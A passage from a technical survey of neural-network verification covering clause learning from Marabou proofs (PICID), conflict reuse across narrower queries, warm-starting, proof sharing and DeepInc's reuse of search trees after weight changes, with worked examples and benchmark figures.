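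The result is {x4 inactive}. It omits the split on x3, which was on the path but which the proof never used. The solver numbers lemmas in the order it derives them, and each lemma's proof may use only earlier lemmas, so the analysis always terminates.

The conflict depends on which proof the solver happened to find. With a = x5 − x3, another valid combination for the same leaf is

0.4a + 0.6x6 + 0.1x4 − 0.2x2 − 0.04 − y = 0

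Its left-hand side is also at most −0.14, but only because a ≤ 0, and that bound comes from making x3 active, so the conflict would contain both phases. PICID uses the weights it is given and does not search for others that might produce a shorter conflict.

### Dropping facts that a proof can do without

A proof can contain bounds it doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, describes how to remove them. The sum only has to be negative, so bounds can be loosened as long as it stays below zero.

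In the example, the margin is 0.14. Without the lemma, x5 could be as large as 0.8, and the maximum of the sum would rise from −0.14 to 0.02, so the solver has to keep the lemma. If the query required y ≥ 0.35, the maximum would be −0.19 with the lemma and −0.03 without it, so the solver could drop the lemma. Dropping it would also remove from the conflict any split that only this lemma relied on.

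The algorithm sorts the lemmas in a proof by how much they contribute and drops the smallest first, until the margin is used up. Isac and colleagues prove that this leaves the fewest lemmas for that list of contributions. It may not leave the fewest in the whole proof, because several steps can share a lemma. Suppose the margin is 1 and two lemmas contribute 0.5 and 0.6. The algorithm can drop only one, so it drops the 0.5 lemma. But if another step also uses that lemma, dropping the 0.6 lemma instead makes the whole proof shorter. The implementation therefore tries to drop only lemmas that nothing else uses yet.

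They tested the method on six benchmarks with the version of Marabou that produces proofs. Depending on the benchmark, their best variant cut the average proof size by 37% to 82% and proof-checking time by about 30% to 88%, while adding up to 20% to the verification time. On ACAS Xu, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 lists of weights to 53,000. Most of the reduction came from discarding lemmas that no later step had used. A verifier therefore derives many facts that are irrelevant to its answer, and many of the splits on a typical path are probably irrelevant too.

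Smaller proofs also saved memory. Out of 180 ACAS Xu queries, the original version ran out of memory on 57 and proved 82 UNSAT. With unused lemmas removed, it never ran out of memory and proved 107, although 29 queries now reached the five-hour limit. Variants that tried to drop more lemmas proved fewer queries, 104 and 96. On a small wine-classification network, the method reduced proofs by only 37%, and Marabou solved slightly fewer queries than before.

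The paper proposed learning conflicts from these proofs as future work, and PICID puts the idea into practice.

### How PICID divides the work

PICID joins Marabou to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. CaDiCaL has one Boolean variable for each ReLU and tracks guesses, learned clauses and backtracking, while Marabou keeps the equations and bounds. They communicate through a standard interface, so another SAT solver that supports it could replace CaDiCaL.

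When CaDiCaL sets a variable, Marabou fixes the corresponding phase and tightens its bounds. If the bounds determine more phases, Marabou passes those phases to CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL may later request an explanation for one of them, and Marabou then derives a clause from the lemma's proof by the same backward analysis. If Marabou finds a contradiction, it returns a conflict clause. Marabou also suggests the next split, using a score that combines its own heuristic with VSIDS, a standard SAT heuristic that favours variables from recent conflicts. Once every phase is fixed, Marabou checks whether a real solution exists.

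PICID can split a difficult query into subqueries and solve them on several cores. Each subquery has its own SAT solver, and the solvers don't share clauses yet.

### Proofs that an independent program can check

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. NeuralSAT's developers acknowledge that bugs, since fixed, caused unsound results at the 2023 verification competition. Rounding errors also cause mistakes. A wrong conflict is especially harmful because the solver keeps using it for the rest of the search.

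PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Each proof begins with the query's equations, bounds and ReLU relations. Each later step derives a clause by a named rule, and the last step derives the empty clause, a contradiction. Marabou's weights become linear arithmetic steps, and CaDiCaL's own proof supplies the logical steps that combine the conflicts. A separate program, Carcara, checks the proof with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but its code is much smaller than PICID's.

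Marabou tests each list of weights before writing it to the proof. If the test fails, PICID leaves a marked hole in place of the argument. A proof with holes doesn't establish the answer, but it shows which parts of the search still need checking.

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs but has no clause learning. They used four benchmarks, ACAS Xu, CERSYVE (neural safety certificates for control systems), SAFENLP (small text classifiers) and MNIST_FC (digit classifiers with 512 or 1,024 neurons). Each query had a time limit of 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC, and 30 minutes for the other two. The speedups in the table are for PICID without parallel solving, on UNSAT queries that all the methods solved.

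| Benchmark (queries) | Marabou, UNSAT / SAT solved | PICID, UNSAT / SAT solved | PICID on 16 cores, UNSAT / SAT solved | Speedup on UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 82 / 40 | 95 / 42 | 110 / 45 | 2.3 |
| CERSYVE (20) | 7 / 10 | 8 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 2.7 |
| SAFENLP (1,080) | 202 / 578 | 246 / 620 | 263 / 632 | 5.0 |
| MNIST_FC (540) | 165 / 36 | 209 / 25 | 215 / 54 | 4.6 |

Writing Alethe proofs slows Marabou down, which makes this baseline easier to beat. But PICID was also 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast on these UNSAT queries as the version of Marabou that writes proofs in its own format, which takes less computation to produce.

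Without parallel solving, PICID answered UNSAT 558 times. In 54 of these cases, the initial simplification solved the query, and PICID doesn't produce proofs for that stage. Of the remaining 504 proofs, Carcara accepted 500 as complete, two had holes, and Carcara rejected two as invalid. With 16 cores, a further 12 proofs exceeded the checker's time or memory limits.

PICID wrongly answered UNSAT on one CERSYVE query, for which Marabou had found a counterexample. PICID's proof had holes at the parts of the search where the error could have occurred, so a user with only the proof would have known not to rely on the answer. The two invalid proofs also came from CERSYVE, on queries that only PICID had declared UNSAT. Isac and colleagues attribute the problems on this benchmark to numerical instability.

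NeuralSAT is faster than PICID, but its answers are harder to check. On ACAS Xu, it proved 135 queries UNSAT, compared with PICID's 95. NeuralSAT's own checker, which also uses floating-point arithmetic, confirmed 58 of those 135 answers, ran out of time or memory on 22, and had no proof to check for the other 55. PICID had 94 complete proofs on the same benchmark.

### Does learning itself make verification faster?

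None of these experiments compares the same verifier with and without clause learning. PICID's comparison comes closest, since both programs use Marabou for the numerical work and both produce proofs. But PICID also chooses its splits differently and uses CaDiCaL for the search, so it is unknown how much of the speedup of 2.3 to 5 times comes from learned clauses.

Duong and colleagues ran an ablation on NeuralSAT that tested restarts. A restart discards the current guesses, keeps the learned clauses and begins again with a different order of splits. On 60 hard image-classification queries, restarts raised the number solved by 20, or 53%, and the median number of splits fell by 9%. Both versions learned clauses, so some of the gain may have come from trying another order. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would help little, but they did not test this.

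Comparisons between tools don't settle the question either. On the same 60 queries, NeuralSAT solved 58, while αβ-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that did not use this kind of clause learning, solved all 60. *NeuralSAT*, a 2025 tool paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, reports almost identical results for the two on a much larger set. NeuralSAT proved 1,296 properties and found counterexamples to 981, against 1,298 and 982 for αβ-CROWN. By then NeuralSAT also searched in parallel and used exact optimisation to fix phases in advance. It placed second in the 2024 and 2025 competitions, so clause learning is compatible with a fast verifier, but computing bounds quickly on graphics processors can evidently achieve as much without it.

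Learning helps least when the answer is SAT. A conflict removes regions that contain no counterexample, but a SAT query ends as soon as the solver finds one, so a lucky choice of branch can matter more than pruning. On MNIST_FC, PICID without parallel solving found 25 counterexamples, while Marabou found 36. PICID also took about 1.5 times as long on the SAT queries that all the methods solved. Liu and colleagues saw a similar weakness in DeepCDCL. A DeepCDCL thread that enters a subtree with no counterexample stays there until it has refuted the whole subtree, while Marabou's threads spread out more widely.

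Easy queries don't benefit much either, because they finish before the solver has learned enough to make up for the time spent on analysis. In NeuralSAT's ablation, restarts slowed the ten queries it solved fastest.

That balance could change when a solver keeps its conflicts for later queries, since it does the analysis once and can use the result many times. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts in this way but do not minimise them. They leave that to future work and cite the proof-minimisation method as one possible approach.

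## What can be reused when the network stays the same and the question narrows?

Once a verifier has proved that certain phases cannot occur together, it can skip that combination in any later query that is no broader than the earlier one. In March 2026, Elsaleh and colleagues built this reuse into Marabou. They proved when these conflicts remain valid, added a component that stores and applies them, and measured the effect on three tasks that produce long series of related queries.

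### When an old conflict stays true

Write X for a query's input region and Y for its forbidden output set. Query q₂ is narrower than q₁ if both concern the same network and

X₂ ⊆ X₁  and  Y₂ ⊆ Y₁.

Shrinking either X or Y narrows the query. Reducing the radius in a robustness query shrinks only X, while raising the threshold in the two-input example from y ≥ 0.3 to y ≥ 0.4 shrinks only Y.

Every conflict of q₁ is also a conflict of q₂. Any input x that solves q₂ also solves q₁, because X₂ is contained in X₁ and Y₂ in Y₁. Its phases are the same in both queries, because they depend only on x and the network. So if no solution of q₁ has a given set of phases, no solution of q₂ has it either.

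The argument doesn't depend on how the solver found the conflict, so it applies to any branch-and-bound verifier. However, the conflict must be correct. If a rounding error produced a false conflict, every narrower query that inherits it may also return a wrong answer.

Conflicts are worth passing on only if the earlier query returned SAT or timed out. If q₁ is UNSAT, no input in X₁ gives an output in Y₁, so every narrower query is also UNSAT and the solver doesn't need to run. If q₁ is SAT, its counterexample may lie outside the narrower region, in which case q₂ still has to be solved. The conflicts record the parts of the search tree that the solver refuted before it found the counterexample, and those parts stay refuted in q₂.

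### The Incremental Conflict Analyser

The Incremental Conflict Analyser stores the conflicts in a pool, grouped by the query that produced them. It also keeps an instance of the SAT solver CaDiCaL, with one Boolean variable per ReLU. All the queries in one task, such as finding the robustness radius for one image, share a pool.

A query then runs as follows:

1. The calling program gives the query an identifier and a list of earlier queries to inherit from. The analyser resets the SAT solver and loads the conflicts of those queries as clauses.
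2. At each node of the search tree, Marabou computes bounds as usual. If the bounds refute the node, Marabou records a conflict taken from the splits on the path and moves on. The analyser discards the new conflict if it already holds one for this query with a subset of the same phases.
3. If the bounds decide nothing, Marabou passes all the phases known at that node to the SAT solver as assumptions. These include phases that the bounds have fixed, as well as those fixed by splits.
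4. If the clauses contradict the assumptions, Marabou prunes the node. Otherwise, unit propagation may imply further phases, which Marabou adds as constraints before it chooses the next split.

Step 4 is sound because every solution of the query satisfies every inherited clause. A node that violates the clauses therefore contains no solution, and a phase that the clauses imply at a node holds in every solution below it.

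In the two-input example, the solver refuted both leaves with x4 inactive before it found a counterexample. If the inputs must now lie between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of −1 and 1, the query is narrower, so the conflict {x4 inactive} still holds. If the pool contains it in this short form, the SAT solver derives "x4 active" at the root, and Marabou never creates the half of the tree where x4 is inactive.

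Marabou, however, stores whole paths rather than the short form, so the pool would contain both {x4 inactive, x3 inactive} and {x4 inactive, x3 active}. Unit propagation derives nothing from these at the root because each clause still has two unassigned literals, so Marabou splits on x4. In the inactive half, interval bounds alone limit y to 0.14, so the solver refutes that half before it calls the SAT solver, and the stored conflicts save no work.

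The conflict clauses from the earlier search help if the region shrinks only slightly. With inputs between −0.95 and 0.95, the interval bound in the inactive half is 0.302, just above the threshold, so the bounds alone can't rule out that half. But one clause requires x3 to be active and the other requires it to be inactive. The SAT solver detects this contradiction, and Marabou prunes the half without splitting on x3. More generally, if the earlier search refuted every leaf below a node, the SAT solver can combine the leaves' conflicts to refute the node itself.

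Whole-path conflicts have no effect within the query that produced them, because every other branch of the search tree takes the opposite side of at least one split on the refuted path and so already satisfies the conflict's clause. The inherited conflicts are therefore the ones that matter here, even though the analyser also adds new conflicts to the SAT solver as it searches. Isac and colleagues extract shorter conflicts from proofs, and these can also prune other branches of the same tree.

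### A false proof from the wrong inheritance

The analyser loads whatever the calling program lists and does not check whether the new query is narrower. A mistake in that list can make the analyser report a false property as proved.

The region with x1 between −1 and −0.9 and x2 between −0.8 and −0.7 lies inside the original box, so the input half of the condition holds. But if the user also tightens the rule from y < 0.3 to y < 0.1, the output half fails, because the solver looks for violations and the forbidden set has grown from y ≥ 0.3 to y ≥ 0.1.

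At the root, the bounds show that x4 lies between −0.24 and −0.08 and x3 between 0.19 and 0.28. This fixes x4 as inactive and x3 as active, and y lies between 0.076 and 0.112. Since y may still reach 0.1, the bounds are inconclusive and Marabou calls the SAT solver. The inherited conflict rules out x4 being inactive, so the SAT solver reports a contradiction. Marabou prunes the root, leaving no nodes to search, and returns UNSAT.

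The correct answer is SAT, because at x1 = −0.9 and x2 = −0.8, x3 is 0.28, x4 is −0.08 and y is 0.112, which violates y < 0.1. The old conflict was valid for the old threshold because y can reach at most 0.16 on the full box when x4 is inactive, but that bound does not determine whether y can reach 0.1.

### Searching for a robustness radius

The first task is to find the largest radius around a given image within which a classifier keeps its label. The program starts with a radius known to be safe and one known to be unsafe, and repeatedly tests a radius between them. An UNSAT answer raises the lower limit, while a SAT answer lowers the upper limit to the counterexample's distance from the image, which may be less than the radius tested.

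Each query reuses conflicts from all earlier queries with a larger radius. In this search, those earlier queries never include a completed proof. After the solver proves a radius safe, the program only tests larger ones, where the conflicts from the proof are not guaranteed to hold. The solver has to cover the whole tree to prove UNSAT, so it discards the conflicts from its most thorough searches.

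If the next query for the ACAS Xu input described earlier used a radius of 0.0375, the solver could reuse conflicts from the three larger radii, where Reluplex found counterexamples, but none from the proof at 0.025.

Timeouts complicate the order of the queries. If the query at the midpoint of the interval times out, the program next tries the point a quarter of the way up, and this query can inherit from the midpoint query. If that times out too, the program tries the point three quarters of the way up, and this query can inherit from neither of the other two.

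Elsaleh and colleagues ran this search on 1,000 MNIST images, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and sought the radius to within 0.001. With conflict reuse, Marabou determined the radius for 185 images, compared with 160 without it. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup.

These averages probably cover the images that at least one version solved. They can't include all 1,000 images with timeouts counted at a common limit, because that limit would have to be at least 315.6 seconds, and the 815 images that the incremental version left unsolved would then push its average above 257 seconds. For more than four fifths of the images, neither version found the radius to the required precision.

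### Splitting the input region

Reusing conflicts is more likely to help in the second task. When a query times out, the program cuts the input region in half along its widest dimension and verifies the halves separately. Both halves lie inside the parent region, so both inherit everything the solver learned before the timeout. If a half times out, the program cuts it again, and its parts inherit from all their ancestors. The two halves of a region can't inherit from each other, because neither contains the other.

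The queries came from a controller for docking a spacecraft, which must reach its target without entering unsafe states. To prove that it will, the engineers train a second neural network as a certificate. Its output must meet the Lyapunov conditions, which together guarantee safe arrival. A verifier looks for states that violate these conditions, and the engineers add those states to the training data and retrain the certificate.

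The full training run produced 680 queries. Marabou solved 189 of them without splitting the region, and Elsaleh and colleagues left these out because conflict reuse could not affect them. For the other 491, the first attempt had a five-second limit, which grew by half with every split, up to 1,200 seconds for the whole query. With reuse, Marabou solved all 491 in 43.9 seconds on average. Without it, Marabou solved 489 in an average of 84.1 seconds, so reuse gave a speedup of 1.92, the largest of the three experiments.

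The task suits the method partly because every split follows a timeout, so a solver that restarts from scratch throws away at least five seconds of work each time. Some of the speedup therefore comes from reusing work that the short time limits would otherwise waste. Different limits would change the baseline's time, and the experiment used only one schedule.

The conflicts are reused between parts of the same query but not between rounds of training, because retraining changes the certificate's weights and therefore the equations on which the conflicts depend.

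### Explaining a decision

The third task is to find a small set of input features that guarantees the network's decision. If the verifier fixes those features at their actual values, the label stays the same however the other features vary. The set is minimal if removing any feature would break this guarantee.

The program starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them in groups. If freeing a group preserves the label, those features stay free. If the solver finds a counterexample or times out, the program divides the group and tries a smaller one. Fixing more features shrinks the input region, so the smaller group gives a narrower query that can reuse work from the earlier one.

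Freeing a group of features again makes reuse harder. The program leaves that group free when it turns to other features, so the new region is usually not contained in any earlier one. The verifier can reuse conflicts only along the branches of the search where it failed to free a group.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested a convolutional network on 1,000 traffic-sign images from the GTSRB dataset. Only 70 images produced any conflicts in queries that ended in SAT or a timeout. The other 930 could not benefit from reuse, and the reported results exclude them. Within the time budget, the average explanation shrank to 848.5 features without reuse and 844.2 with it, a difference of about 0.5%.

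The two versions differed slightly more in their progress over time. For roughly the first 20 seconds they were about equal, with the ordinary one sometimes ahead, presumably because the incremental one was spending time recording conflicts. After that, the incremental version tended to reach a given size sooner, which may matter to a user who stops the search early.

The procedure also repeats some queries. Suppose it fails to free a group of four features, divides the group and succeeds with the first two. According to the published pseudocode, it then tries to free the last two while keeping the first two free, which repeats the query that failed. If the first attempt ended in SAT, the program could reuse that answer without calling the solver. Repeating the query after a timeout makes sense because the inherited conflicts give the solver a head start.

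### What the speedups measure

The table gives averages per task. An "effect" is either a node that the SAT solver pruned or a phase that it implied.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanation | 848.5 features | 844.2 features | 92.1 | 2.3 |

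Few of the stored conflicts have any effect. There was one effect for every 13 conflicts in the radius search, one for every five in input splitting and one for every 40 in the explanation task. Long conflicts are a likely reason. A conflict with 20 phases prunes a node only when all 20 hold there, and implies a phase only when 19 do. A narrower region changes the bounds, which can change the order in which Marabou splits, so the same 20 phases may never hold together again. Even if they do, the bounds alone may already have refuted the node, as in the small example.

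A few effects could still save a lot of time, because pruning a node near the root removes everything below it. But Elsaleh and colleagues do not report how many nodes each version explored or how deep in the tree the effects occurred, so it is hard to tell whether fewer than two effects per task can explain why input splitting took half as long.

Another change to Marabou could explain some of the difference. An appendix describes a push and pop mechanism for input and output constraints, so the solver doesn't have to encode the network again for each query. This saves time even if the solver never applies a recorded conflict.

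The paper describes the baseline only as non-incremental and doesn't state whether it also had push and pop. If it didn't, the speedups include the effect of push and pop as well as that of conflict reuse. This probably matters least in the radius search, where a task lasts several minutes, and most in input splitting, where the first attempts last only five seconds. Running Marabou with push and pop but an empty conflict pool would separate the two effects.

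Users may also have to wait for an incremental mode. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a short tutorial presented at a workshop in July, covers solver options for parallel solving, branching heuristics and proof production, but no incremental mode. The tutorial may have omitted it for brevity.

Elsaleh and colleagues suggest two extensions besides shorter conflicts. A solver could keep other facts it derives, such as relations between neurons, though each kind would need its own soundness argument. It could also use old conflicts to choose splits, for instance by starting with the ReLUs that appear in many of them. A poor choice of splits can slow the solver but can't produce a wrong answer, so this second use would not require the new query to be narrower.

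### When the question widens

A conflict always stays valid when the question narrows, and many conflicts also stay valid when it widens. In the two-input example, let both inputs range from −r to r. With x4 inactive and x3 active, the refuting row is y = 0.1x4 − 0.2x2 − 0.04, so y is at most 0.2r − 0.04. With both neurons inactive, y is zero. The conflict {x4 inactive} therefore holds for the query y ≥ 0.3 as long as r is below 1.7. A solver that stored this bound with the conflict could test a larger radius by substituting the new r. The analyser stores only the phases, so it must discard the conflict once r exceeds 1.

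Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, published in September, tested reuse of this more flexible kind. They encoded queries as mixed-integer linear programs, in which variables restricted to 0 or 1 represent the phases, and solved them with SYMPHONY, an open-source solver. SYMPHONY can keep the search tree of one problem and start the next from it. At each node it also keeps a bound expressed as a linear function of the constraints' right-hand sides:

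lᵢ(d) = cᵢᵀBᵢ⁻¹d + βᵢ

Here d is the vector of right-hand sides, Bᵢ is the basis from the node's linear program, cᵢ contains the corresponding objective coefficients and βᵢ collects the terms for variables fixed at their bounds. If a new radius changes only d, the solver can get a valid bound by substituting the new values, whether the radius has grown or shrunk. If the bound is too weak to close the node, the solver continues the search there. The bound is no longer guaranteed to be valid if the new radius also changes coefficients on the left-hand side, such as the constants that many encodings use to represent ReLUs.

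Bosman and colleagues paired queries about the same image and network for which the solver had proved robustness at two different radii, then used the query with the smaller radius to warm-start the one with the larger radius. Conflicts learned at the smaller radius can't be reused at the larger one. On the network with two layers of 256 neurons, warm starts reduced the average solving time over 648 pairs from 730 to 83 seconds. Across the three networks they tested, warm starts from UNSAT queries also solved 170 queries that had reached the one-hour limit from a cold start.

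SAT queries, by contrast, became slower when the solver reused the old search tree. On the same network, the average time over 120 pairs rose from 142 to 731 seconds, and 116 of the pairs took longer. The paper is inconsistent about where the solver starts for these pairs, giving the larger radius in its description of the experiment and the smaller in its discussion of the results. In either case, searching from an old tree is a poor way to find a counterexample that a fresh search would find quickly.

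It is too early to compare these speedups with those in Marabou, because a slow baseline leaves more time to save. SYMPHONY is a general-purpose solver without the bound propagation or attacks that specialised verifiers use, and Bosman and colleagues warn that their baseline is not state of the art.

Explanation tasks also offer a way around the direction problem. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes FaVeX, which keeps the leaves of the last search tree as lists of splits. The next query starts from those leaves and computes new bounds for each. Together the leaves cover every combination of phases, so the method is sound for any later query on the network, including one that frees more features. The solver skips the nodes above the leaves but has to check every leaf again, whereas a valid conflict needs no checking.

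Starting from the root is faster than reusing an old tree if the tree has thousands of leaves and the new query needs only a few splits. De Palma and colleagues therefore discard the old leaves when there are too many, with a limit tuned for each benchmark. When FaVeX tests features one at a time, it also discards them after a timeout, because reusing a tree that was too large to finish would probably lead to another timeout.

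FaVeX also reuses failed searches for a counterexample, keeping the point from each that came closest to changing the label. When it frees another feature, it holds the previously freed features at that point's values and varies only the new one. On the smallest networks tested, FaVeX was up to 13 times as fast as earlier explanation methods, mostly because of this search, and it did not use the old leaves there. Conflicts can't guide the search in this way because they only identify regions without counterexamples.

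A verifier can also test for containment at a hidden layer instead of at the input. Suppose it has shown that the two-input network is safe whenever x5 lies between 0 and 0.25 and x6 between 0 and 0.33, because y is then at most 0.298. For the input box from −0.2 to 0.2, x5 is at most 0.08 and x6 at most 0.32, so the box is safe. The region with x1 between 0.3 and 0.5 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4 doesn't overlap that input box, but x5 is zero throughout it and x6 is at most 0.24. The verifier can therefore use the same hidden-layer box to prove this region safe without computing the output.

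Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied such boxes, called templates, in incomplete verifiers, which compute bounds but do not split until they reach an answer. A match saves only the layers after the template. If the network has L layers, the template sits after layer k, a fraction ρ of the queries match, and creating and checking templates adds a fraction c to the original running time, the speedup is

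1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

If a network has seven layers, the template is placed after the second, and half of the queries match it, the speedup is at most 1.56 times, even if the templates add no computation. If few queries match, the templates slow the verifier down.

Matching depends on how similar the neuron ranges are across queries. A template has to contain the range of every neuron in every query it covers, so any ReLU whose phase is undecided in one of those queries is undecided in the template too. When different queries leave different ReLUs undecided, a template that covers them all becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that the matching rate varied widely with the network, its training and the property. Their tool, FastCert, samples a few queries before deciding where to place templates, or whether to use any. On a large set of queries about changes to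 a few pixels, it was 1.13 times as fast on average as the existing template method.

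## What can be reused when the weights change?

When a network's weights change, any conflict a verifier learned earlier may no longer hold. The list of case splits can still be reused, because its combinations of neuron phases together cover every input for any network with the same neurons, whatever the weights. In February 2023, Yang and colleagues built DeepInc on this idea. It goes through the original network's search tree leaf by leaf and checks whether the old result still holds for the new network.

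Bosman and colleagues suggest that many old results may remain approximately valid after light retraining. This makes the old tree a good place to start, although approximate validity is not enough for a proof.

### The problem DeepInc solves

DeepInc takes an original network f, an input region X, a set P of acceptable outputs, and the complete record of Marabou's search for an input in X that f maps outside P. It also takes a modified network f′ with the same layers and neurons as f but different weights and biases. It must decide whether f′ maps every input in X to an output in P. Yang and colleagues posed this as a new problem for SMT-based verification. Two months later, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) presented IVAN, a branch-and-bound verifier for modified networks.

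The restriction to weights matters because each split in the old tree is tied to a particular neuron. If an engineer deletes neurons to shrink the network, some of those splits will refer to neurons that no longer exist. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) addresses incremental verification of compressed networks, including those whose structure has changed.

For each leaf, the record contains the result and the phases fixed on the way there. For an UNSAT leaf, it also contains the last tableau. DeepInc uses this tableau to identify which variables were basic and which row produced the contradiction. Its coefficients are out of date, but DeepInc can recompute them from the new weights.

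### How DeepInc works through the old tree

DeepInc first runs DeepPoly on the new network over the whole input region. If the resulting bounds exclude every forbidden output, the answer is UNSAT and the old tree isn't needed. Otherwise, DeepInc deletes every branch that the new bounds make impossible. For example, if a neuron's input used to range from −0.02 to 1.6 and now ranges from 0.01 to 1.6, its ReLU is always active, so DeepInc removes the inactive branch and everything below it.

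If the old answer was SAT, DeepInc returns to the leaf that contained the counterexample, fixes the same phases and runs an ordinary Reluplex search there. If that search fails, it tries the leaves that the original search never visited, and then the old UNSAT leaves. Yang and colleagues chose this order because they expected most leaves to keep their old result, which makes an unvisited leaf a better place to look for a counterexample than one the solver has already refuted.

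DeepInc visits the unexamined leaves in order of their distance from the old SAT leaf. If A(v) is the set of phases fixed on the path to leaf v, the distance between v and v′ is the number of phases that appear in only one of the two sets:

d(v, v′) = |(A(v) \ A(v′)) ∪ (A(v′) \ A(v))|

In the two-input example, the SAT leaf has x4 active and x3 inactive, and the unvisited leaf has both active. They differ only in x3's phase, so each set contains one phase that the other lacks, and the distance is 2. In a deep tree, this order also tends to put small subproblems first. If the SAT leaf lies 40 splits down, an unvisited leaf that branches off at the last split is at distance 2, and one that branches off at the first split is at distance 41. The distant leaf has only one phase fixed and covers an entire side of the first split, so DeepInc leaves the largest unexplored part of the problem until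 the end.

If the old answer was UNSAT, every leaf is an UNSAT leaf. DeepInc handles each of these as follows:

1. It fixes the leaf's phases and runs DeepPoly on the new network.
2. It sets up a linear program from the new equations, the input region, the forbidden outputs and the fixed phases, with the triangle relaxation for each ReLU whose phase is still undecided. If this program has no solution, the leaf is UNSAT.
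3. If the program has a solution, DeepInc looks up the variables in the row that refuted the leaf in the old network. It minimises and maximises each of them over the linear program, which gives tighter bounds.
4. It rewrites the new equations by Gaussian elimination so that the old basic variables are basic again. It then tests whether the recomputed row is contradictory within the tighter bounds.
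5. If the row is not contradictory, DeepInc starts a full Reluplex search inside the leaf, using the tableau and bounds it has just computed.

The linear program is included because DeepPoly works only forwards and so cannot use a fixed phase to tighten bounds in the same layer or earlier ones.

### Why a bad guess cannot cause a wrong answer

Every split in the old tree sends inputs with x ≥ 0 down one branch and inputs with x ≤ 0 down the other, whatever the formula for x. Every input of the new network therefore satisfies the phases of at least one leaf, so the property holds for f′ exactly when every leaf is UNSAT for f′. Removing impossible branches does not affect this, because no input of the new network can reach them.

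Even if a leaf was refuted with the old weights, DeepInc declares it UNSAT only after refuting it with the new ones, through the linear program, the recomputed row or a complete Reluplex search. A SAT answer comes with an actual counterexample. The algorithm is therefore sound and complete, provided the arithmetic is exact. Rounding errors are as much of a risk as in Marabou, on which DeepInc is built.

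The search can still be slow if the old tree is a poor match for the new network. The old tree may split on neurons that no longer matter and omit the ones that do. For instance, a ReLU that was always active in the original network may have an undecided phase in the new one. The old tree doesn't split on that ReLU, so DeepInc has to relax it or split on it during a fresh search.

### The two-input network with new weights

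In the two-input network, y = 0.4x5 + 0.6x6, and the solver looks for y ≥ 0.3. Suppose retraining changes the weight 0.4 to w. In the old leaf with x4 inactive and x3 active, the row with the old basic variables becomes

y = 0.25w x4 − 0.5w x2 − 0.1w

With x4 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ −1, the right-hand side is at most 0.4w, so the recomputed row refutes the leaf when w < 0.75. At w = 0.75, the corner (−1, −1) gives x3 = 0.4, x4 = 0 and y = 0.3, so the old conflict is false for w ≥ 0.75.

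The outcome is different if the earlier solver used the triangle relaxation and refuted the half with x4 inactive without splitting on x3. The old tree then has a single leaf there, with x3 undecided. The relaxation allows x5 to reach 0.622, so y is at most 0.622w, and the linear program has no solution while w is below about 0.482. The conflict {x4 inactive} stays true until w reaches 0.75, but above 0.482 DeepInc needs more work to prove it.

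At w = 0.5, for example, the linear program has a solution. To reach y ≥ 0.3, x5 must be at least 0.6, which under the relaxation requires x3 ≥ 0.35. Since x1 ≤ x2 in this half, that is possible only if both inputs lie between −1 and −0.9. On this box, x3 lies between 0.33 and 0.42, so its ReLU is active and needs no relaxation. The output is then at most 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, which is below 0.3 and refutes the leaf.

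Yang and colleagues added an optimisation in which DeepInc bounds only the network's inputs, rather than every variable in the old row, and then runs DeepPoly again from the smaller box. For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, bounding the inputs takes ten linear programs per leaf. The table shows each method's results in the example.

| New weight w | What DeepInc needs to refute the leaf with x4 inactive |
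|---|---|
| below 0.482 | one linear program |
| 0.482 to about 0.594 | tighter input ranges and new bounds |
| about 0.594 to 0.75 | a fresh search, which splits on x3 |
| 0.75 or more | impossible, because the leaf contains a counterexample |

For this query, DeepInc would never reach the UNSAT leaves. At the old counterexample, (0.675, 0.05), x5 is zero, so y is 0.3 for any w.

If the other output weight falls from 0.6 to 0.57, the old point gives y = 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.285, which obeys the rule, so it is no longer a counterexample. DeepInc then searches the same leaf, where x4 is active and x3 inactive. The point (0.75, 0.08) lies in that leaf, with x3 = −0.006 and x4 = 0.536, and gives y = 0.3055, which violates the rule. The answer is still SAT, and the solver does not need to examine any other leaf.

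The old counterexample was fragile because Simplex typically sets variables exactly to their bounds. Here it stopped at y = 0.3, the lowest value that violates the rule, and any reduction of the weight on x6 makes such a point acceptable. The leaf still contains other counterexamples after larger reductions. Its largest x4 is about 0.686, so it contains a counterexample until the weight falls below 0.4375. At 0.43, the leaf is UNSAT, and DeepInc moves on to the unvisited leaf with both neurons active, where the corner (1, −1) violates the rule with y = 1.008.

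Yang and colleagues work through two modified versions of this network. In one, DeepInc finds a counterexample in the old SAT leaf after a single pivot. In the other, whose weights differ a lot from the originals, ordinary Reluplex searches show that the old SAT leaf and the unvisited leaf are both UNSAT. DeepInc then refutes the two old UNSAT leaves immediately, and the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT.

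### How fast DeepInc was

Yang and colleagues picked five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks at random. They checked four of the safety properties from the Reluplex paper and three local robustness properties with radii of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.01. They first used Marabou to solve each query on the original network. Then they changed the weights at random and gave the new network to both Marabou, which started from scratch, and DeepInc, which also received the search from the original network. Each run had a limit of 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, on a laptop with eight cores.

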